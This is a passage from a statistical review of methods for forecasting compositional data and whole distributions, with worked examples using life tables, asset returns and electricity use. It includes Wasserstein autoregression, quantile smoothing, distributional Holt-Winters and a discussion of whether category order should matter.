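The last term can be positive and large. Suppose the mean shares are (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) in half of all periods and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) in the other half. The means of the first two parts have a covariance of 0.0025. With a concentration of 50, the Dirichlet term is −0.0018, so the overall covariance is positive. Wind and solar both gained share in the US energy data between 2010 and 2025, and a Dirichlet model with a changing mean can reproduce that joint rise.

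This answers the objection for movements that the model predicts but not for surprises. Given the past, the one-step-ahead errors of any two shares still have negative covariance. Further ahead, or when the forecaster averages over uncertain coefficients, the means are uncertain too and the covariance can become positive. The restriction to negative covariance matters most for sums of shares. Suppose two parties have mean shares of 0.30 and 0.20 and the concentration is 99. The Dirichlet gives their combined share a standard deviation of 0.050. If their errors actually had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.074, and the Dirichlet's interval for the coalition's vote would be about a third too narrow.

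The British expenditure data allow a partial test. With exports as the reference, the Dirichlet requires all three pairs of log-ratio errors to have the same covariance, ψ′(α₄), while the VAR lets the covariances differ. The standard deviations and correlations that Zheng and Chen report for the VAR imply nearly equal covariances of 0.00121, 0.00123 and 0.00114. The error variances fit less well. Subtracting the average covariance from the variance of consumption's log-ratio leaves about 0.0001 for consumption itself, but a Dirichlet with a concentration of 8,159 requires about 0.00025 for a part that makes up half the total. Consumption was steadier than the Dirichlet allows for a part of its size, so the link between size and noise seems to be the more serious restriction in these data.

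The Bayesian studies give little evidence for or against this objection. Their published coverage figures are for one share at a time, and such intervals can be accurate even when the covariances are wrong. Zheng and Chen suggest a generalized Dirichlet distribution, which has extra parameters for the dependence between parts. When positive covariance is essential, Katz and Weiss suggest either the generalized Dirichlet or a normal distribution on the log-ratios. Both options need more parameters than a Dirichlet with a single concentration.

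## Forecasting whole distributions through cumulative and quantile functions

In a distributional time series, each observation is a probability distribution, such as a yearly life table or a daily histogram of returns.

### Change as movement along a scale

The share of deaths at age 75 can rise for decades and then fall because the peak of the distribution passes through that age as it moves to older ones. A model that treats each age's share separately has to reproduce this rise and fall at every age, while a model of how the distribution moves needs only the speed of the peak.

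Zhang, Kokoszka and Petersen (2020), in *Wasserstein Autoregressive Models for Density Time Series*, call such differences "horizontal" variability, because the curves differ in where their mass lies rather than in their height at fixed points. Their example is the five-minute returns of XLK, a fund that tracks American technology and telecommunications shares, with 78 returns on each of 305 trading days. On a volatile day the distribution spreads out. Demographers describe deaths in similar terms. Basellini and Camarda, in *Modeling and forecasting age at death distributions*, describe changes in mortality by the most common age at death and the variability of deaths before and after it.

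The two views give different averages. Suppose ages at death follow a bell curve centred on 60 in one period and on 80 in another, with a standard deviation of 5 years in both. Averaging the heights of the curves gives peaks at 60 and 80, few deaths at 70 and a standard deviation of 11.2. Averaging the quantiles gives a single peak at 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If people gradually lived longer, the single peak is the better guess for the years in between.

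Treating change in a distribution as movement along the scale can give misleading results. In two simplified life tables, everyone dies either at birth or at 80, with 10% dying at birth in the first table and 2% in the second. Averaging the tables' quantiles gives 2% of deaths at birth, 8% at age 40 and 90% at 80, although nobody dies at 40 in either table. Averaging the shares at each age gives a sensible 6% at birth. The case for treating change as movement is therefore strongest for distributions with one main peak that shifts, widens or leans to one side.

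### Cumulative functions, quantile functions and Wasserstein distance

The cumulative function F(x) is the share at or below the value x. The quantile function Q(u) reverses it, giving the smallest x at which F(x) reaches u. If half of all deaths occur by age 84, then F(84) = 0.5 and Q(0.5) = 84. Neither function ever decreases. If everyone lives two years longer, Q rises by 2 at every u, while F changes by different amounts at different ages.

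The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another. In the version that most of these methods use, moving a share of the mass costs that share times the squared distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest total cost. On a line, the cheapest plan keeps the mass in order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution becomes the lowest tenth of the other. The distance between distributions μ and ν therefore has a simple formula:

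W(μ, ν)² = ∫₀¹ [Q_μ(u) − Q_ν(u)]² du

Suppose the four people in one group die at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the four in another die at 64, 72, 84 and 92. The gaps between deaths of equal rank are 4, 2, 4 and 2 years. Their mean square is 10, so the distance is √10, or about 3.16 years. The optimal transport map, T(x) = Q_ν(F_μ(x)), sends each value to the value of equal rank in the other distribution, so it sends 60 to 64, 70 to 72, and so on.

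The Wasserstein distance based on plain instead of squared distance is the area between the two cumulative curves. Shang and Haberman show that the gap in life expectancy at birth equals the male curve minus the female curve, summed over all ages. In the Australian tables, the male curve never lies below the female one, so this gap is also the Wasserstein distance between the sexes, in years.

An average distribution has a simple form too. Jiang and Bigot (2026), in *Wasserstein auto-regressive models for modeling multivariate distributional time series*, define it as the distribution with the smallest mean squared Wasserstein distance to the observations. Its quantile function is the ordinary average of theirs:

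Q̄(u) = (1/n) · [Q₁(u) + … + Q_n(u)]

An unrestricted forecast of a cumulative or quantile function may decrease somewhere, which would mean a negative share in the first case and quantiles out of order in the second. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### The cumulative logit method

Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths*, forecast life tables through the cumulative function:

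1. Add up each table's shares of deaths from age 0, which gives the cumulative share D(t, x) for year t and age x.
2. Take logits, Z(t, x) = ln[D(t, x) / (1 − D(t, x))], which can be any real number.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds a few fixed age patterns whose weighted sums come close to every year's curve.
4. Forecast the weight of each pattern by exponential smoothing and rebuild the curve from the forecast weights.
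5. Return to cumulative shares with D = exp(Z) / (1 + exp(Z)).
6. Subtract each cumulative share from the next one to recover the share of deaths at each age.

The cumulative share is always one at the last age, so its logit would be infinite. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* leaves that age out of the logits, then restores the value of one before subtracting consecutive cumulative shares to get the share at each age. The forecast shares add up to one because the intermediate cumulative shares cancel.

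Because a table with 111 ages needs compression, Shang and Haberman reduce it to principal components, using either six or a number chosen by a statistical rule. They either forecast men and women separately, stack the two sets of curves and analyse them together, or split each set into a trend common to both sexes and a sex-specific remainder.

Demographers have long used logits for life tables. *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* (2026) traces the practice to a 1971 model by Brass, in which the logit of the share surviving to each age is a linear function of the corresponding logit in a standard table. The surviving share is 1 − D, so its logit is −Z.

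Logits also work well when a distribution shifts over time, at least for one shape of distribution. If ages at death follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, with centre m and scale s, then Z(x) = (x − m)/s. When the centre moves up by v years of age per calendar year, the logit at every age falls linearly by v/s per year. Averaging the logits of two such curves with the same scale gives a logistic curve with a single peak halfway between theirs. Actual life tables have a long left tail and some infant deaths, so the match is only approximate.

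Nothing in the published steps stops the forecast cumulative curve from decreasing. The inverse logit keeps values in order, so D decreases exactly where the forecast Z does. Every observed Z rises with age, but forecasting the weights of several patterns separately can produce a combination that doesn't. Here is a small example with three age groups, where the forecast continues each logit in a straight line:

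| Year | Share, group 1 | Share, group 2 | Share, group 3 | Logit up to group 1 | Logit up to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | −1.386 | −0.405 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.650 | −1.099 | −0.619 |
| 3 (forecast) | 0.308 | −0.005 | 0.697 | −0.811 | −0.833 |

The two logits cross, so the middle group gets a negative share. In their comparison of 24 countries, Shang and Haberman attribute the method's accuracy to the "monotonicity constraint" of the cumulative transformation. The observed curves satisfy that constraint, but none of the steps they list imposes it on the forecast.

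In life tables, the risk of forecasting a negative share is greatest in childhood, when few people die and the cumulative curve is almost flat. If the cumulative share is 0.0030 at one age and 0.0031 at the next, the logits differ by only 0.033, so the forecast share is negative if the forecast error on the logit scale drops by more than that between the two ages. Around age 85 the difference in logits might be 0.16. Smooth age patterns help because they make the errors at neighbouring ages similar, but they don't guarantee a valid forecast.

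A forecaster can repair a decreasing curve by sorting its values, which in the example gives shares of 0.303, 0.005 and 0.692. Brass's model forecasts a + b · Z(x), where Z is a standard curve. If b is positive, the forecast rises wherever Z does and needs no sorting, but it can change in only two ways, through a and through b.

### The log quantile density transform

Another way to guarantee a valid forecast is to work with the slope of the quantile function. For a distribution with density f, this slope is 1/f(Q(u)), which is always positive, so its logarithm can be any real number. The log quantile density transform, which Jiang and Bigot credit to a 2016 paper by Petersen and Müller, is:

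ψ(u) = ln Q′(u) = −ln f(Q(u))

To return, the forecaster takes exponentials, which makes every slope positive, and adds them up from a starting value:

Q(u) = Q(0) + ∫₀ᵘ exp(ψ(s)) ds

If Q is the quantile function and ψ(u) = log Q′(u), the density at the value Q(u) is exp(−ψ(u)). The forecaster can apply principal components and ordinary time-series models to ψ, and any curve these methods produce gives an increasing quantile function.

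The gaps between quartiles give a coarse version of the calculation. Suppose a day's returns run from −2% to 2%, with quartiles at −0.5%, 0% and 0.5%. The gaps are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and their logarithms are 0.405, −0.693, −0.693 and 0.405. If the forecast adds 0.2 to the two outer logarithms, the outer gaps become 1.83 points. With the median held at 0%, the returns then run from −2.33% to 2.33%, and the quantiles stay in order.

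If every distribution covers the same range, from a to b, the inverse has to rescale the slopes so that they fill it:

Q(u) = a + (b − a) · ∫₀ᵘ exp(ψ(s)) ds / ∫₀¹ exp(ψ(s)) ds

The gaps between quantiles at evenly spaced probability levels add up to the length of the range. Dividing each gap by that length (closure) therefore gives a composition, which the transform treats much as log-ratios treat shares.

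Zhang and colleagues object that the original transform requires all the distributions to cover the same range, which is often untrue of real data. A later modification drops this requirement, but they point out that it corresponds to no meaningful distance between densities and can behave badly near the ends of the range if the density falls towards zero there. The logarithm of a tiny density is large in magnitude and hard to estimate. Errors also accumulate, because an error in one gap between quantiles shifts every quantile beyond it. Jiang and Bigot also object that the transform ignores the geometry of the space of distributions. These objections give reason to expect problems in the tails, but they don't prove that the forecasts are worse.

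### Wasserstein autoregression

Zhang and colleagues model the quantiles without taking logarithms. In their model with one lag, the gap between the latest distribution and the average distribution shrinks by a constant factor:

Q_t(u) − Q̄(u) = β · [Q_{t−1}(u) − Q̄(u)] + error

Setting the error to zero gives the forecast:

Q̂_{n+1}(u) = β · Q_n(u) + (1 − β) · Q̄(u)

The estimate of β compares each day's deviation from the average with the next day's, adding up over all ranks u:

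β̂ = Σₜ ∫₀¹ [Q_t(u) − Q̄(u)] · [Q_{t+1}(u) − Q̄(u)] du / Σₜ ∫₀¹ [Q_t(u) − Q̄(u)]² du

The numerator sums over the first n − 1 days and the denominator over all n. Suppose the return distributions on four days have the same shape and are centred on zero, with 95th percentiles of 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their average is 2, so the deviations are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The products of neighbouring deviations sum to 1 and the squares sum to 4, so β̂ is 0.25. The forecast 95th percentile is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.25, and all the other percentiles scale in proportion.

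When β is between 0 and 1, the forecast is a weighted average of two non-decreasing quantile functions, so it is non-decreasing too. When β is −0.5, the forecast is 1.5 · Q̄(u) − 0.5 · Q_n(u), which decreases wherever the latest quantile function is more than three times as steep as the average one. Versions with several lags can also produce forecasts that decrease.

Zhang and colleagues deal with an invalid forecast by computing its cumulative function as the fraction of ranks whose forecast value is at or below x:

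F̂(x) = fraction of u in (0, 1) for which β · Q_n(u) + (1 − β) · Q̄(u) ≤ x

This sorts the forecast values, because it counts how many lie below x regardless of which rank each came from. The result is always a valid distribution, so the method includes the repair that the cumulative logit steps lack.

The model itself still needs a condition to keep the values of its simulated or true distributions in order. If V(x) is the distance that the model moves the value x of the average distribution, the condition is V′(x) > −1. For example, if the model moved 60 to 70 and 61 to 68, V would fall from 10 to 7 within one year of age, and the two values would change places.

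The condition holds if the slope of each random error stays between −(1 − |β|) and 1 − |β|. With β = 0.9, a single shock can then stretch or squeeze distances along the average distribution by at most 10%. That is restrictive for markets, whose volatility can double overnight. The condition can also hold without this limit, and the forecasting formula doesn't use it, but the limit shows that the theory fits gradual changes better than sudden ones.

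In simulations of a model with three lags, the estimates were biased towards zero in short series. The true value of the first coefficient was 0.825, and its estimates averaged 0.756 with 50 observations and 0.821 with 1,000. Their root mean squared error fell from 0.159 to 0.032.

The larger limitation for trending data is that forecasts return to the average distribution. The forecast h steps ahead is Q̄(u) + βʰ · [Q_n(u) − Q̄(u)]. Suppose the latest median age at death is 84, the historical average is 76 and β is 0.9. The forecast median is then 83.2 next year and 78.8 in ten years, which would reverse decades of progress. The model suits daily returns, whose spread rises and falls, much better than life tables.

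### Models that apply autoregression to transport maps

The autoregressive transport models of Zhu and Müller (2023) treat transport maps as the data. One version has almost the same forecast as Wasserstein autoregression. As Jiang and Bigot present it, this version takes a point on the path between the average distribution and the latest one, then applies a random increasing map as noise. Applying an increasing map keeps the values of the quantile function in order, which adding a random function may not do. Another version models the maps between successive observations, so it predicts the next change from previous changes. Ghodrati and Panaretos (2024) use iterated transportation, in which increasing maps, some fixed and some random, transform each distribution into the next. The next distribution then depends on the past only through the current one.

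Jiang and Bigot extend the idea to several distributional series at once, as a VAR does for numbers. Their data include the age distributions of the European Union's 27 countries. They first re-express every series so that its average is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each country's forecast starts from a weighted combination of all the countries' latest deviations from that average. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to at most one, which ensures that the quantile functions never decrease. This restriction also sets many weights to exactly zero, which reduces the number of links between countries. But it prevents the model from capturing cases where ageing in one country predicts the opposite in another.

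### Wasserstein exponential smoothing

A forecaster who does not expect the series to return to an average can smooth the quantiles. Matsubara, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting*, move the forecast distribution a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new observation, along the path that the optimal transport map defines. On a line this means applying the ordinary smoothing rule at every rank:

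new forecast Q(u) = (1 − α) · old forecast Q(u) + α · observed Q(u)

If α is 1/2, the old forecast puts equal shares at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the observation puts them at 64, 72, 84 and 92, then the new forecast puts them at 62, 71, 82 and 91. A weighted average of two quantile functions never decreases, so the forecast is always a valid quantile function. The method works on the sorted sample of returns or meter readings and needs no smooth density.

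The forecaster chooses the α that minimizes the average squared Wasserstein distance between each past forecast and the distribution that followed. With both distributions represented on the same grid of quantiles, each squared distance is the mean of the squared differences between corresponding quantiles.

The method guarantees a valid forecast only if all ranks share one α. Suppose two neighbouring ranks have forecasts of 80 and 82 and observed values of 90 and 91. With an α of 0.8 for the lower rank and 0.1 for the upper one, the new forecasts are 88 and 82.9, which are out of order. The extreme quantiles of 78 returns are much noisier than the median and would benefit from heavier smoothing, which a shared α rules out. Using a single α for all log-ratios has a similar drawback, although its purpose was to make forecasts independent of the reference part.

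The method's theory resembles the state-space model of ordinary smoothing, with a random increasing map turning each forecast distribution into the next observation. Matsubara and colleagues assume that these maps are independent over time and that the average movement is zero at every point on the scale. They also assume that the variance of the movement in any one period is the same at every point. Under these and some technical conditions, the estimate of α approaches the true value as the series grows. In 18 simulated settings, with α between 0.2 and 0.8 and series of 100 to 1,000 observations, the estimates showed no substantial bias.

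The equal-variance assumption is hard to reconcile with changing volatility. If a market becomes 20% more volatile and the distribution widens around zero, a return of 0.1% moves by 0.02 percentage points and a return of 1% moves by 0.2 percentage points, so the variance of the movement grows with the square of the return. Smoothing still gives valid forecasts, and α may still be easy to estimate, but the published proof doesn't cover this case.

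Like simple exponential smoothing of numbers, the method forecasts no further change after the first step. In the life-table example, the median would stay near or a little below its last smoothed value of 84 at every horizon. This forecast is better than a return to 76 but still misses a steady rise.

### Distributional Holt-Winters

The Holt-Winters method adds a trend and a seasonal pattern to exponential smoothing. For a single number, both are amounts added to the level. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces these amounts with increasing maps that move every value of a distribution. A map that adds 2 to every value shifts the whole distribution, while one that adds 1 to low values and 5 to high ones also widens it.

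The level is a distribution with quantile function L(u), B is the trend map, and S is the latest seasonal map for the period being forecast, such as the same month a year ago. The forecast applies the trend and then the season:

forecast Q(u) = S( B( L(u) ) )

When the new distribution arrives, the forecaster updates all three components. With P(u) = B(L(u)) for the level after the trend, and S⁻¹ for the map that removes the seasonal effect, the updates are:

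new L(u) = (1 − α) · P(u) + α · S⁻¹(observed Q(u))

new B = (1 − β) · B + β · (map from the old level to the new level)

new S = (1 − γ) · S + γ · (map from P to the observed distribution)

Here α, β and γ are smoothing weights between 0 and 1, so β has a different role from the one it has in Wasserstein autoregression. Suppose a city's households have the electricity use below, the trend map adds 1 to every value, the seasonal map multiplies by 1.2, and α is 1/2:

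| Distribution | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old level | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| After trend | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| Forecast, after season | 13.2 | 25.2 | 49.2 |
| Observation | 14.4 | 26.4 | 54.0 |
| Observation without season | 12 | 22 | 45 |
| New level | 11.5 | 21.5 | 43 |

The level rose by 1.5 at the first two percentiles and by 3 at the last. With β = 0.2, the new trend map adds 1.1 to values of 10 and 20 and 1.4 to a value of 40, so the model now forecasts faster growth in heavy users' consumption. With γ = 1/2, the new seasonal map turns 11, 21 and 41 into 13.8, 25.8 and 51.6, so it no longer multiplies every value by the same number.

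The method keeps the forecasts valid because applying two strictly increasing maps in turn, reversing one, or taking a weighted average of two gives another strictly increasing map. The maps must also be continuous and cover the whole line, and must not stretch the tails so far that the variance becomes infinite. Jiang and colleagues satisfy the last condition by storing each map at a finite set of values, interpolating how far it moves points between those values, and holding that movement constant beyond the lowest and highest.

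The method starts by averaging the distributions for each season over an initial stretch of data. The average of these seasonal distributions is the first level, and the maps from that level to each season are the first seasonal maps. The parameters α, β and γ are then chosen to minimize the average squared Wasserstein distance one step ahead, as in Wasserstein exponential smoothing, which is the special case where the trend and seasonal maps leave every value unchanged. Ordinary Holt-Winters is the special case where each distribution is a single number and each map adds a constant.

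To forecast several steps ahead, the forecaster applies the trend map once for each step and then the latest map for the season being forecast. Over ten steps, a trend map that adds 1 each time adds 10, and one that multiplies by 1.05 multiplies by 1.63, with no damping factor to slow the growth. Jiang and colleagues prove that the one-step forecast minimizes expected squared Wasserstein distance when the model's random movements average zero given the past. This result doesn't generally extend to longer horizons, because applying a curved map to an average differs from averaging the mapped values.

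A valid forecast distribution can still contain impossible values. A trend map that subtracts 1 from every value would eventually forecast negative electricity use, and one that adds years to every age at death puts no upper limit on the ages it forecasts. Forecasts from smoothing alone stay within the range of past data. For quantities that are always positive, such as retail turnover, a forecaster can apply the method to logarithms and convert the quantiles back.

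### Putting quantiles back into bins

Quantile methods are easiest to apply to raw data, such as individual returns. Published compositions are often binned, as in a histogram or a table of deaths by year of age, and an averaged quantile usually falls between bins. If the median is 70 in the old forecast and 73 in the observation, averaging them with α = 1/2 gives 71.5, which isn't one of the table's ages. Someone who needs shares then has to reallocate the probability mass to the bins.

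Take three bins, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The old forecast has shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the observation has 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and α is 0.3. Placing each share at the middle of its bin puts the old forecast at 0.5 and 1.5 and the observation at 1.5 and 2.5, so the new forecast has half its mass at 0.8 and half at 1.8. There are several ways to continue:

- Assigning each value to the bin that contains it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the forecast doesn't change at all. If the forecaster starts the next update from these shares and the same observation returns, the forecast will never move.
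- Splitting each value between the two nearest midpoints, according to how close it is to each, gives 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15.
- Spreading each share evenly over its bin before averaging also gives 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. The old forecast then covers 0 to 2, the observation covers 1 to 3, and the new forecast covers 0.3 to 2.3.

A forecaster should therefore keep the exact quantiles from one update to the next and allocate them to bins only when reporting a forecast.

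The last two answers match those from ordinary smoothing of the shares, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the first bin. If mass is spread evenly within each bin and the whole distribution shifts by one bin or less, a single smoothing step gives the same shares whether it is applied to the quantiles or to the shares themselves. Smoothing quantiles makes a difference in that step only if the distribution moves further than the width of a bin or changes shape. Coarse bins can therefore remove much of the benefit of describing change as movement.

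Spreading mass evenly within bins also requires knowing both limits of each bin. A life table's last group, "110 and over", and a histogram bin for all returns above 5% have no upper limit. The forecaster has to choose one, and the choice affects the Wasserstein distance, which squares the distances in the tail.

Bins create a further difficulty for distributional Holt-Winters because its implementation needs strictly increasing quantiles. If a bin holds a tenth of the mass at one value, the quantile function is flat over a tenth of the ranks. Jiang and colleagues adjust repeated values before building the maps. Wasserstein exponential smoothing can average flat stretches directly, but its results still have to be assigned to bins.

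Matsubara and colleagues cite work from 2011 in which Arroyo and co-workers smoothed histograms directly with barycentric histograms, which are averages based on a distance between distributions. The cumulative logit method avoids the allocation problem because it forecasts the cumulative share at fixed boundaries, such as the end of each year of age. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the share in each original bin, provided the forecast curve doesn't decrease.

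## Whether the order of the categories should count

Order matters in a life table, where it shows deaths moving to older ages, but not in a table of car brands. Quantile methods depend on the order of the categories, but the Aitchison distance, an unrestricted log-ratio VAR and the Dirichlet distribution do not.

### Relabelling the categories

The squared Aitchison distance is a sum with one term per part, so reordering the parts of both compositions in the same way only rearranges the sum. The Dirichlet density is a product with one factor per part, so reordering the shares doesn't change its value as long as each share keeps its own mean. In a VAR, relabelling the parts works like changing the reference part, so it changes only the labels on the forecasts.

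So none of these methods builds in the fact that bin 2 is next to bin 3. A VAR fitted to a long record could show that growth in bin 2 tends to come before growth in bin 3, but nothing in the model makes that link more likely in advance than one from bin 2 to bin 40. A century of life tables is far too short to estimate the links between all pairs of bins separately.

Specialists in compositional data favour this property, permutation invariance. Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues list it with scale invariance and subcompositional coherence as a condition that every method should meet, and *Robust Principal Component Analysis for Compositional Tables* (2019) calls it "an expectable assumption for any reasonable statistical processing". Statisticians who model single categorical outcomes have a different rule for ordered categories. *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical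 data* (Peyhardi, Trottier and Guédon, 2014) cites Peter McCullagh's 1978 proposal that no relabelling should affect a model for unordered categories, while reversing the whole scale should be the only change of order that leaves a model for ordered categories unaffected. The Wasserstein distance meets the standard for ordered categories, because reversing a scale of equal bins preserves the distance between every pair of bins and any other rearrangement changes some of those distances.

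Peyhardi and colleagues tried the rule on data about boys' ages and the severity of their disturbed dreams. Severity has four ordered levels, which can be arranged in 24 ways. The multinomial logit, a regression that models log-ratios to a reference category, fitted all 24 arrangements equally well. Models of cumulative probabilities with a symmetric link fitted each arrangement as well as its reverse, but their fit otherwise varied with the arrangement.

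### A misplaced peak and a moving one

Suppose a distribution over five bins has 0.80 in one bin and 0.05 in each of the others, and the peak should be in bin 3. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance based on the unsquared distance between bins, with neighbouring bins one unit apart.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Aitchison distance from truth | Cost of moving mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
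| Truth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| Forecast A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.92 | 0.75 |
| Forecast B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.92 | 1.50 |

Each forecast has one share 16 times too large and one 16 times too small, so both Aitchison distances are √2 · ln 16. Correcting the forecasts means moving 0.75 of the mass by one bin in Forecast A and by two bins in Forecast B. If the bins are ten-year age groups, the mean age at death is 7.5 years too low in Forecast A and 15 years too low in Forecast B, a difference that would matter to a pension fund.

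Replacing the Aitchison distance with another bin-by-bin measure wouldn't take the order of the categories into account. Cha's *Comprehensive Survey on Distance/Similarity Measures between Probability Density Functions* (2007) reviews 45 measures, including the Euclidean, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler families, and notes that shuffling the bins doesn't change any of them.

The same blindness affects forecasts of trends. Suppose the peak moves from bin 1 to bin 2, and the forecaster extends that change by one more period:

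| Period | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3, from log-ratios | 0.0002 | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 3, from quantiles | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bin 2 grew 256-fold relative to bin 1, so the log-ratio forecast repeats that growth and puts nearly everything in bin 2. Bins 3, 4 and 5 kept the same ratios to each other, so the method has no basis for moving probability to bin 3 rather than to bin 4 or 5. In the quantile forecast, the ranks that moved from bin 1 to bin 2 move on to bin 3. A share of 0.05 that was already in bin 2 stays there, so the quantile values are out of order until the forecaster sorts them.

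The quantile forecast is better if the peak keeps moving in the same direction. But if a pension reform had moved most retirements from age 60 to age 65, there would be no reason to expect them to move to 70 next, and the log-ratio forecast would be more accurate.

### Smooth curves and principal components

The flat floor of 0.05 makes this example unusually hard for log-ratios. Take instead a discrete bell curve, in which the share of bin i is proportional to exp(−(i − m)²/2), and let its centre m move from 1 to 2. Extending the log-ratios in a straight line now gives the right answer:

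| Period | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.346 | 0.077 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.424 | 0.257 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| 3, from log-ratios | 0.054 | 0.244 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |

The forecast is exactly the bell curve centred on bin 3. The Aitchison distance also grows with the size of the error here. The curve centred on bin 2 is 3.16 from the forecast, and the curve centred on bin 1 is 6.32 from it. Because the distance is permutation invariant, shuffling the bins would not change these numbers. They can still reflect distance along the scale, because a more distant peak leaves larger ratios between the shares.

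This success depends on knowing tiny shares precisely. If bin 5 had a share of 0.005 in period 1 instead of 0.0002, its forecast would be 0.002 instead of 0.054. A sample of a few hundred observations could not reliably distinguish those two starting shares.

When a bell curve moves without changing its width, the change in its log shares is a straight line across the bins, so one principal component of the clr curves can represent the whole movement. *Changing reference measure in Bayes spaces with applications to functional data analysis* (Talská, Menafoglio and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with 81 log-normal densities, which are bell curves in the logarithm of the variable. The densities combine nine locations with nine spreads and are cut off at 1 and 10. With all parts of the scale weighted equally, one component accounted for 96.1% of the variation and ordered the densities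 by location. A second accounted for the other 3.9% and ordered them by spread.

Actual deaths by age are less regular, but the approach is the same. Jiménez-Varón, Sun and Shang (2024), in *Forecasting density-valued functional panel data*, use life tables for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1959 to 2020, in which the peak of deaths moves to older ages. They take the clr of each curve, separate out the average patterns for the country, each state and each sex, and forecast the remainder using principal components. A component that lowers the log shares of younger ages and raises those of older ones can continue the peak's shift to older ages.

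The components learn this from past data, and without smoothing they would learn it equally well if the ages were shuffled. They can only recombine patterns that have already occurred. If the peak in the flat-floored example had only ever been in bin 1 or bin 2, bins 3, 4 and 5 would have had equal shares in every period. Every forecast built from the components would also give those three bins equal shares, so none could put the peak in bin 3. Life tables give the components more to learn from, because a peak that moves from 75 to 80 also raises the share of deaths at 90.

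### Bin widths and Bayes spaces

The Aitchison distance also depends on where the forecaster draws the boundaries of ordered bins. If every bin is split into two equal halves, each share and the geometric mean are halved, so each clr value stays the same but appears twice. This doubles the sum of squared differences and multiplies the distance by √2. In the five-bin example, the distance rises from 3.92 to 5.55, although the distributions are the same. The distances based on moving mass stay at 0.75 and 1.50 if the mass is spread evenly within each bin and the forecaster keeps the original units.

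Multiplying all the distances by the same factor doesn't change which forecast is closest, but splitting only some bins can. Suppose the true shares of three bins are equal. Forecast A makes the first bin 2.2 times as large as each of the others, and Forecast B makes the third bin twice as large as each of the others. Their Aitchison distances from the truth are 0.644 and 0.566, so B is closer. Splitting the third bin in half changes the distances to 0.683 and 0.693, so A is then closer.

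Bayes spaces extend the Aitchison geometry from a list of shares to a density curve and remove this dependence. They use a reference measure, which sets how much each stretch of the scale counts. By default a stretch counts in proportion to its length. For two histograms with densities f and g, meaning shares divided by bin widths, the formula that Talská and colleagues give for the distance reduces to:

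d(f, g)² = Σᵢ wᵢ · [hᵢ − h̄]², where hᵢ = ln(fᵢ/gᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the width of bin i and h̄ is the width-weighted average of the h's. Two half-width bins together count as much as the bin they came from, so the five-bin distance stays at 3.92 and Forecast B stays closer than Forecast A in the three-bin example. The distance still depends on the units, since measuring ages in months instead of years multiplies every width by 12 and the distance by √12. Scaling the weights to sum to one would prevent this, but Talská and colleagues warn that it can give incoherent results when an analyst later studies only part of the scale.

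The weights don't have to follow length. Talská and colleagues argue that an extra €100 a month matters more to someone who earns €1,000 than to someone who earns €10,000, so an analysis of incomes might give more weight to the lower end. They tested this on household incomes in the 20 Italian regions, using nine equal income classes up to about €117,000 a year. With equal weighting, differences between the north, centre and south accounted for 68% of the variation in the regions' scores on the main component. With weights that declined exponentially with income, the figure was 72% at the rate of decline they chose to maximize it and 50% at the steepest rate. Because of how they chose the rate, the small gain isn't independent evidence for the weighting, but the drop to 50% shows that the choice of weights matters.

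*Dimension reduction of multivariate densities in Bayes spaces* (2026) suggests giving less weight to parts of the scale with few observations or large measurement errors. *Additive Density Regression* (2025) uses reference measures that combine an interval with separate points, which would suit a wage distribution that includes a group of people who earn nothing.

Bayes spaces solve the problem of bin widths but still ignore the order of the categories. Cutting the scale into equal intervals and shuffling them leaves the distance between any two distributions unchanged, so with the default reference measure the forecasts that peak in bins 1 and 2 are still equally far from the truth. Order matters only if the analyst also requires the curves to be smooth. Talská and colleagues did this with the Italian incomes by fitting a smooth curve through the clr values of the nine classes.

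### When order should not count

A Wasserstein distance requires a distance between every pair of categories, and car brands have none. Numbering them alphabetically would make a customer's move from the first brand to the fifth count four times as much as a move to the second, so renaming a company could change the forecast. Setting every distance to one avoids this, but the Wasserstein distance then equals the total share that has to move. In the five-bin example it would be 0.75 for both forecasts, so it would ignore order too.

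Some sets of categories are only partly ordered. A pollster might place parties from left to right but have no place on that line for undecided voters. For such cases, Peyhardi and colleagues propose combining a model for unordered categories with one for ordered categories. A forecaster could model the log-odds of being undecided and treat the remaining votes as a distribution on the left–right scale.

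Even when there is a natural order, relative changes in small shares may matter more. Suppose the last of five bins doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, while the other four are equal and shrink slightly to make room:

| Change | Aitchison distance | Cost of moving mass |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of 0.80 moves by one bin | 3.92 | 0.75 |
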